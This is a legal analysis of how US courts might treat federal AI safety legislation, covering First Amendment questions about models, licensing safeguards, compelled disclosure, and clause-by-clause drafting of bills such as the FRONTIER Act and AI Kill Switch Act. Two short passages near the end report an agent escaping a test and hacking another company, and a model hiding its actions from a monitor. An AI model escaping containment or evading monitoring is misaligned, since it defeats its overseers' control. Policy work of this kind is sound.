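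Justice Gorsuch thinks the Court should now revive the nondelegation doctrine, since Congress gave independent agencies broad powers on the assumption that Presidents would not control them. But *Slaughter* may have made a majority for a stricter test less likely, because it removes much of Justice Kavanaugh's objection to broad delegations to independent agencies. In his concurrence in the FCC case, he found these more troubling than broad delegations to officials who answer to the President.

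### Whether a model is speech

The outcome of the First Amendment argument is the hardest to predict. A law that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, the kind of limit on speech that courts distrust most. The testing statute is a prior restraint only if releasing a model counts as speech, and that may differ for the model's code, weights and outputs. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of possible limits on dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms but not weights.

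Their main precedent on code concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The government told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. A district judge held that the program's source code was speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but did not extend its ruling to object code, which normally only machines read. The opinion never became binding, since the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules.

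Weights resemble object code in that nobody can read them like a text. An open-weight developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, so publishing them conveys something to specialists. Even if a court accepted this, the department would have a good second argument. In 2001 another appeals court held that a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but that the government could restrict it because of what it did when someone ran it. A test for dangerous capabilities also measures what a model does when someone runs it.

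A model's answers look more like speech, but it is less clear whose speech they are. Mark and Scher think the law will protect people who use a model to express themselves, as it would with any other tool, and will not give the model its own rights. A developer might claim the answers as its own expression, citing *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as protected editorial judgement.

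Several justices doubted that this reasoning extends to AI. *AI's Challenges to Free Speech Doctrine* (Bangert, 2025) quotes Justice Barrett, who joined the majority but asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if an AI system decides what counts as "hateful". Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, noted that even the engineers do not fully understand such decisions. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a companion chatbot's answers were speech.

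The Court's TikTok ruling of January 2025 also helps the government. TikTok argued that Congress was interfering with its choice of videos by forcing its Chinese owner to sell it. The justices unanimously upheld the law because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million Americans, a reason unrelated to speech.

### What licensing before release would have to satisfy

If a court treated releasing a model as speech, the first dispute would be about how strictly to review the testing statute. The developer would argue that evaluators judge a model by the content of its answers, so the government must show that the statute is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The department would argue that it cares only whether the model gives real help to someone attacking a network or making a virus.

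The department could win even under the stricter test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, although the ban restricted speech. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. The department would have more trouble justifying tests of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including mediocre ones, so the exemption for models that show little ability in a brief screening test would also help.

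The licensing procedure would matter just as much. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema manager showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court allowed film licensing only with three safeguards. The censors had to decide within a short, fixed period. If they wanted to ban a film, they had to go to court and justify the ban. The court then had to rule promptly.

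Mark and Scher expect courts to treat licensing of model releases as this kind of administrative restraint, which can be lawful if it has enough safeguards. They contrast it with a scheme for classifying AI research as secret, which courts would see as a classic prior restraint and allow only against a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. The testing statute does not stop anyone from publishing a paper, so it avoids this stricter standard.

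As written, though, the statute has none of the *Freedman* safeguards. It sets no deadline for evaluators and provides no quick route to a judge. A 30-day limit, after which a developer may release its model, would supply the first safeguard. The word "safe" is also a weakness, because courts object to licensing rules without clear standards, which could let an official refuse a licence out of dislike for the speaker. An evaluator told to fail models for expressing certain political opinions would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

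Mark and Scher conclude that administrative law is a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment. That seems right for a model that customers use only through the developer's servers, which looks more like a service than a publication. It is less certain for open weights, because releasing them means publishing a file, and denying a license would keep that file from everyone.

### Forced disclosure and the xAI suits

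A narrower law might only require developers to publish information, but compelled speech can also violate the First Amendment. Since a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, courts have been lenient when a government requires a business to state "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. The requirement must be reasonably related to a proper purpose, such as preventing deception, and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter about other required statements. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post notices about the state's free or low-cost abortions.

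Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, show where courts may draw the line for AI. In one, the court blocked a state requirement that online companies assess and report how their products might expose children to harmful material. It held that the state was forcing companies to give opinions on a contested subject, even though the reports would go to officials rather than the public. In the other, it sided with Elon Musk's X against a law that made social networks report how they define categories such as hate speech and extremism.

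A required report of a model's size, the tests its developer ran and the scores would probably count as factual. A required explanation of how the model might harm society would be closer to the assessments that the Ninth Circuit rejected. The example rule requires little explanation of this kind, since an outside evaluator would produce the findings and the developer would not have to endorse them.

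Musk's AI company, xAI, has made these arguments against two states. On 29 December 2025 it sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. The last claim has some support in a 1984 Supreme Court case, which held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing test data that officials had promised to keep secret.

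In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the California law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown the law would make it reveal any trade secret. He also doubted the company's claim that consumers could learn nothing useful from knowing what data a model was trained on. His order was preliminary and did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

In the Colorado suit, which concerned what a model does, xAI argued that the state's requirement to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to build the state's opinions into its chatbot, Grok. The Justice Department added a claim that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any judge had considered either argument.

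The free-speech claim would have faced a serious difficulty because the Colorado law covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and refusing someone a loan is not an expression of opinion. A law that told a general chatbot what to say about race or politics would be much more vulnerable. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon resembles such a law even less than Colorado's law did, as long as evaluators test only for dangerous abilities.

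## How Congress could write an AI safety statute that survives challenge

Congress could fix most of the faults in the testing statute by adding clauses. Each clause suggested below would block a particular kind of legal challenge, though usually with a drawback. Three House bills show how legislators have handled the same problems. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill that grew out of it, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. The same day Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model.

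### Naming the power and its limits

A plain grant of the disputed power would do most to defeat a major questions challenge:

> The Secretary may prohibit the release of a frontier model until it has passed testing for dangerous capabilities.

If Congress wrote compulsory testing into the statute, a developer could no longer argue that Congress had never considered it. This would be politically difficult, since legislators would have to vote openly for something close to a licence.

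Neither of Obernolte and Trahan's texts contains such a clause. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases it, and larger developers must also hire auditors. The Commerce Department could block a model that did badly only by using an emergency power. If the department issued the example rule under this Act, a developer would argue, probably successfully, that Congress had considered how to stop a dangerous release and had chosen emergency orders instead of a general testing requirement. The June draft gives the department a slightly stronger basis for the rule because it allows rules on "thresholds" for managing catastrophic risk, but a court might well find that word too vague to support a ban on release.

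The bill closest to the example rule is an older one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for government testing before sale (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A statute of this kind should state whether a model that fails may still be sold, because judges might otherwise hold that the power to test models does not include the power to block their sale.

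Congress should also settle who may change the definition of a frontier model:

> "Frontier model" means a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary may by rule raise, lower or replace this measure so that the term covers the models most likely to cause mass casualties.

This would defeat the suit over the mediocre chatbot, because the department, not the judge, would choose between a fixed threshold and a moving one. Courts could still enforce the stated purpose as a limit. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares how much freedom earlier texts gave the regulator. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the compute figure but not the $100 million cost floor. President Biden's executive order let the Commerce Department choose the technical conditions themselves.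 The paper warns that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, so a definition based on it can stop serving its purpose. That is a good reason to let the department replace the measure as well as the number.

The FRONTIER Act lets the department raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the department must take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which mostly justify a lower one. By the first review, due after two years, models trained with far fewer operations may match today's frontier models, and the department could not bring them within the Act. The sponsors wanted to spare smaller companies, as Representative Scott Franklin explained in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's revenue and spending tests already exempt such companies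 from the audits and safety frameworks, but every developer above the compute threshold must publish reports on its models and report safety incidents. Congress could apply a size test to those two duties as well, and then let the department lower the threshold without catching start-ups.

Of the other two texts, the Great American AI Act draft lets officials only recommend new definitions to Congress, while the AI Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to rewrite its definitions of the covered companies and technology every year. Annual rewrites keep the definitions current, but each one is a new rule with a new record, so the department could face a new lawsuit every year. Letting the department update them when needed would be legally safer than requiring it to do so annually.

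Small drafting errors also matter when a company has billions of dollars at stake. The FRONTIER Act refers to "subsection (l)" for its definition of a frontier model, but its definitions are numbered, not lettered. A judge would very likely read this as the twelfth definition, since l is the twelfth letter. An error in the penalty clause for the assessment rules is harder to correct. The clause covers a subsection about state attorneys general, which places no duty on developers, and omits the duty to keep records. A developer that destroyed its records might owe no penalty under that clause, though the government could still seek an injunction.

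A list of factors would help against two constitutional arguments, that Congress had given away its lawmaking power and that officials could refuse a licence out of dislike for the speaker:

> In setting the passing standard, the Secretary shall consider how much real help a model gives to someone planning a mass-casualty attack, whether similar help is freely available, and the cost of testing and the delay it causes. The Secretary may not consider the political opinions a model expresses.

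The list of factors should be short because a court will check whether the department considered every item, as the SEC found with its duty to consider efficiency. The AI Kill Switch Act's list includes any other factor the Secretary thinks relevant. This protects the department if it relies on something Congress did not foresee, but it gives judges less of a limit to enforce.

Under the main standard in the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safety measures are adequate if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This standard is specific enough to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but it would be awkward to apply because evaluators would have to decide how much weight to give a disaster whose probability nobody knows. The developer would start with an advantage in any dispute because it can show evidence of benefits, such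 as the number of paying customers.

### Duties that do not wait for a rule

Congress can also place a duty directly on developers:

> Beginning one year after enactment, a developer shall test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release and publish the results.

A court would have no department rule to vacate or reasoning to reject, so challengers could make only constitutional arguments. An administration that disliked the duty could not repeal it, although it could decline to enforce it.

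Starting a year after enactment, Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they had. A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, the June draft allowed 15 days.

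The drawback of this approach is vagueness. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how xAI complies with a similar California law by publishing a framework that covers its risk management only in general terms. An Illinois law requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, but few exist for frontier AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) objects that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules rely on methods that do not yet exist. A prosecutor enforcing a vague duty would also have to persuade a judge that the developer's reading was wrong, with no agency rule to fill in the details.

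Bullock therefore sees the power to make rules as the main advantage of a federal law over the state ones. Direct duties work best as a minimum that applies while the department writes more detailed rules and after a court strikes those rules down. A default clause can connect the two:

> If the Secretary has not issued testing rules within 18 months, developers shall follow the protocol in the Schedule to this Act until those rules take effect.

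Without a default rule that applies until the agency issues its own, an agency can weaken a statute by doing nothing. A court can order a late agency to act, but it will not write the rule itself. Congress used such a default in 1984, when it barred landfills from taking certain hazardous wastes if the EPA missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards. Biden's executive order and SB 1047 also included fallback definitions to apply until the regulator adopted its own. The drawback is that legislators must write a testing protocol that will age quickly. An unwilling administration could also switch off the default by issuing a weak rule, and a safety organisation would struggle to show the injury it needs to challenge that rule in court.

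The FRONTIER Act has no fallback if the government fails to license evaluators. Under section 5, the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. This duty starts a year after the department first licenses an evaluator with room to take on a client, so an administration could keep it from ever starting by licensing nobody. The Great American AI Act draft set a fixed date instead, so developers could have broken the law because the government was late in issuing licences. Congress could solve both problems by having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation carry out the assessments until a private evaluator has a licence.

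The FRONTIER Act leaves a similar gap in state enforcement, because state attorneys general can sue only after opting in under regulations that the department may issue but does not have to.

A third clause would let the department act quickly at the start:

> The Secretary may issue the first rules under this Act without prior notice and comment. These rules expire after 18 months unless the Secretary replaces them after considering public comments.

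Congress could answer the procedural attack by exempting the first AI safety rules from advance public comment. The FRONTIER Act gives the department 180 days to issue its first rules but requires the ordinary APA procedure, in which White House review and public comment alone can take 240 days. The AI Kill Switch Act allows only 90 days. Officials would have to miss the deadline or skip the comments, and courts do not usually accept a statutory deadline alone as good cause for skipping them. An interim rule could contain mistakes like the "ghost rates" in the surprise-billing rule, so the exemption should cover only the first rules and should expire.

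### Steering the lawsuits

Congress can decide where companies sue and how long they have:

> A person may challenge a rule under this Act only in the D.C. Circuit and within 60 days of its publication, unless the grounds arose later. No court may review the rule's validity in an enforcement case.

This clause would stop companies from choosing a sympathetic judge in Texas. A start-up founded in 2035 could not challenge the rule just because the company was new, as *Corner Post* now allows. A developer that missed the deadline could not wait for a penalty case and then challenge the rule, which *McLaughlin* permits unless Congress has ruled it out. The clause would also remove the district court stage, which takes nine months in the timeline for the example rule. The drawback is that a single panel of three judges would decide whether the rule stands nationwide, so one mistaken ruling could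 end it. A company that did not exist in those 60 days might also argue that it never had a fair chance to be heard.

The FRONTIER Act has most of these protections, but only for emergency orders. All suits over those orders would go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. A developer could not reopen the question of an order's validity in a penalty case. A company could challenge the Act's ordinary rules, which cover safety frameworks and evaluators, in any district where it can file, for up to six years after the rules first injured it.

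Congress could also settle the dispute over vacatur for its own statute by letting the court leave a flawed rule in force while the department fixes it.

Severability, meaning that the rest of a law survives if a court strikes down one part, needs more thought than most bills give it:

> If a court holds any provision of this Act invalid, the rest remains in force. If it holds the power to approve evaluators invalid, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation shall conduct the tests.

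The opening sentence adds little, because courts already presume that Congress would want the rest of a law to survive. The sentence about evaluators matters more, because without a backup tester, the ban on untested releases would probably fall if a court struck down the power to approve evaluators. But the legislators who opposed testing would have little reason to agree to a backup.

The FRONTIER Act has no severability clause, which is a serious gap because the act would override state law. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new duties on developers about disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. This bar would remain even if a court struck down the matching federal duties, so states could not replace them. Congress could prevent this by providing that section 9 has no effect while a court order suspends those duties.

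The last clause in this group concerns fines:

> The Secretary may ask a federal district court to impose a civil penalty, and the defendant may demand a jury.

Requiring the government to sue for penalties in court removes the *Jarkesy* problem but slows enforcement. Both of Obernolte and Trahan's texts take this approach, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. They let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who have opted in sue, so enforcement does not depend wholly on the Justice Department's willingness to act. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would impose penalties itself after a hearing, of up to $2 million a day for lacking the ability to shut a model down and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The common law had no equivalent offence, so the department might win a challenge under the 1977 workplace-safety precedent. But the drafters could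 avoid the argument by copying the FCC's system, in which a company can refuse to pay and insist on a jury.

### A narrow emergency power

An emergency power would give officials a lawful way to act quickly against one model, so that they need not stretch export law as they did in June:

> If the Secretary finds in writing that a model poses an imminent risk of mass casualties, the Secretary may suspend its release for up to 30 days. The developer may seek immediate review in the D.C. Circuit.

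The written finding gives a judge something to review, and the time limit and quick route to court meet much of what *Freedman* requires. But an order may expire while the danger remains, so the statute needs to allow renewal on fresh evidence.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed procedure for emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days and show adequate evidence. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it only on new findings. A court may set aside a final order as arbitrary or unlawful.

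This is much better than a private letter with no evidence attached, but courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. Under section 8, the Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it before a judge. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, well within that limit. The Secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, but a 45-day delay may be enough for a hostile official.

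The Act makes an exception for a claim that the section, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A claim like Anthropic's is different because it alleges that officials used a power to punish speech. Judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims, so a court might hear one anyway, but a short clause could remove the doubt.

The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is weak too. It covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A danger that is foreseeable today but years away is arguably a present risk, so the government could claim that almost any powerful model qualifies. A court looking for the best reading would probably expect "imminent" to require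 more. Congress could require the Secretary to find that the harm is likely within, for example, 90 days.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In a case like Fable's, officials might try to avoid Section 8 by citing a lesser danger, such as foreign hackers who might do a few million dollars of damage. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by covering action taken "in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a judge could examine whether the stated reason was the real one.

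The AI Kill Switch Act has fewer safeguards. Homeland Security could act once it decided that a "covered incident" had occurred, and a model concealing its actions from a monitoring system would count even if nobody was harmed. The department's order would have to be proportionate but would have no end date. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and no response for five days would count as a refusal. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

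The definition may even miss the best-known incident of that month. In July an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Homeland Security would answer that an escaped model is no longer being tested, and it would probably be right, but the drafters could easily state this in the bill.

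### Precise powers and flexible measurements

Most of these clauses make the statute more precise, which helps in court. The refrigerant law survived partly because Congress fixed the schedule, and the Clean Power Plan failed because "system" could mean almost anything. But precise wording is less likely to cover problems that emerge later. The 1970 term "air pollutant" was broad enough to cover greenhouse gases in 2007, but a list of the pollutants known in 1970 would have left out carbon dioxide.

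Congress can reduce this conflict by writing precise rules on the questions that concern judges and leaving the department to settle details that will change with the technology. Legislators can decide now who must comply, what the department may forbid and how large a fine may be. The department can then decide, under a stated purpose, how to measure danger, which tests to use and what score counts as a failure. The Institute for Law & AI's paper suggests a similar approach to definitions, in which Congress sets the basic definition in the statute and the agency adds detail that it can update.

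Legislators who distrust an agency may prefer a statute with an expiry date. The main AI provisions of the Great American AI Act draft, including its power to make rules and its override of state laws, would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date forces Congress to return to the subject and limits the damage of a bad rule. But the example rule would take almost four and a half years to go from proposal to a Supreme Court decision, so a developer that won a stay early in the case might only need to wait for the statute to expire. A better statute would end the override of state law after three years, to press Congress to act, but keep the safety duties in force.

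### Where the bills stand

The three serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues counted were all still proposals on 4 December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the AI Kill Switch Act this year. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

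| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Commerce Secretary and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency |
| What Congress delegates | Minimum quality of safety frameworks, licences for auditors | Minimum content of frameworks, licences for evaluators, higher thresholds | Which companies and models count, the standard for shutting down |
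| Suits over rules | No special provisions | No special provisions | No special provisions |
| Suits over emergency orders | No emergency power | District court in Washington, final orders only | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Weakest point | Power to make rules ends after three years | Assessments wait for the first licensed evaluator | Orders have no end date |

Another flaw in the Great American AI Act draft is that it bars the government from regulating a company using information that the company shared with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The clause encourages companies to be candid, but the department needs test results to justify a rule, and a developer could ask a court to disregard any obtained through its cooperation. The FRONTIER Act has no such restriction.

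Bullock points out that the draft requires a company to hire an auditor and give it access, but may not require the company to act on the auditor's findings. He thinks the department might try to close this gap by rule, but warns that courts have been sceptical of reading rulemaking powers that broadly. The FRONTIER Act partly closes the gap by requiring a developer to describe how it will respond to each recommendation, and the evaluator to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. If the opinion is unfavourable, however, the government can compel a change only when the danger is imminent enough for an emergency order.

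The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would be easier to defend in court because it requires only information. Designated developers would report dangerous behaviour and security failures to the Commerce Department within seven days, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation (PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*). The bill's weak point is that nobody would have to report if the department designated no models. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

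State law has been a harder political question than any of these clauses. Safety groups attacked the June draft for overriding state laws on model development (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), and groups representing industry and labour opposed it too (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Bullock would accept an override limited to the subjects that the federal law regulates. He thinks the draft's phrase "specifically regulating" is likely to reach further, and no earlier override uses it, so courts would have no precedent to follow. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute response to Washington Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell's own frontier AI framework, that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it replaces the state laws. Whichever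 side wins, vague wording would lead companies to challenge state laws in court one at a time.

### Bringing deference back by statute

Some legislators want to reverse *Loper Bright* rather than draft around it. The Stop Corporate Capture Act, sponsored by Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Elizabeth Warren, would write Chevron deference into the APA. House Republicans, by contrast, passed a bill in 2023 that would have told courts to decide all legal questions afresh, but it did not become law.

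Because the Supreme Court relied on the wording of the APA, Congress could in principle change the wording. A narrower version would apply to one statute:

> In any dispute over this Act, a court shall accept the Secretary's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous term.

Congress has legislated about deference before, as when the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the D.C. Circuit to defer to neither side in certain disputes between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. That instruction raises no constitutional difficulty, but requiring judges to accept an agency's reading of a statute when they think it is wrong may intrude on the judicial power, as Justice Thomas and the fishermen's lawyer both argued.

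The clause above also has practical drawbacks. Deference helps whoever controls the agency, so an administration that opposed testing could define "frontier model" too narrowly to cover almost anything, and judges would have to accept that reading unless it was unreasonable. The clause would also do little to defeat a major questions challenge, since courts withheld deference on such questions even while Chevron was in force.

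If Congress let the department define "frontier model" by rule, the department would get nearly everything it would want from restored deference on that term, at much lower risk. A court would still decide for itself what Congress had delegated, but the Supreme Court expressly approved such delegations in *Loper Bright*. Restored deference would help mainly with ambiguities that nobody noticed when the law passed, which was Justice Kagan's concern. For those, supporters of AI legislation would probably do better to give the department a general power to fill gaps by rule, but only for a list of stated purposes.

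### Routes that need less rulemaking

Congress could make developers liable for the harm their models cause and let judges and juries decide the cases. No agency would be involved, so a company could not challenge an agency's power, procedure or reasons. The developer would instead dispute causation, since the direct cause of the harm is usually a criminal who used the model, and it might claim that the model's answers were protected speech.

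Liability also applies only after harm has occurred. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot let people sue over a legal violation that has not concretely harmed them, so a risky release that happened to end well would rarely lead to a damages award. Damages may not deter the worst cases either, because many developers could not pay them. The department's hypothetical attack, which killed 10,000 people, would cost $130 billion. Congress could require insurance, but setting the amount would probably take an agency rule.

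The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed evaluators from nearly all suits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, but it weakens one of the few pressures on evaluators to be strict.

The government can use procurement terms to require safety tests, refusing to buy models that have not passed. The APA exempts contracts from notice and comment, although a separate law requires public comment on important procurement policies. Conditions on the product being bought are fairly safe from challenge, as Judge Lin accepted when she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Conditions that reach the rest of a company's business are riskier. President Biden relied on a 1949 procurement law when he required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against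 Covid-19, and several appeals courts blocked the order, partly under the major questions doctrine. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not make groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt an official position on prostitution. A contract could probably require safety tests of the models an agency buys, but a requirement that the company test every model it sells would face both objections.

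Procurement rules also have no effect on a developer that does not want federal business. The Institute for Security and Technology lists a purchasing requirement among the measures that depend on tests nobody has yet developed.

Companies need no new law to hire private auditors, and the six signatories of the September accord have agreed to do so. But a company that exaggerates its auditor's findings could face a deception case at the FTC. If rivals agreed not to release any model that a shared auditor had failed, a customer or competitor could accuse them of illegally restricting trade. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law, but the exemption would need clear limits.

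The larger worry is the quality of the audits. Bullock expects auditors paid by developers to compete by being lenient, unless a regulator licenses them and sets minimum standards. Making an auditor's verdict binding would also raise a constitutional problem, because the Constitution limits Congress's ability to give government power to private bodies. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI auditor that could keep a model off the market would need the same kind of government review, and the developer could challenge the reviewing official's decision in court.
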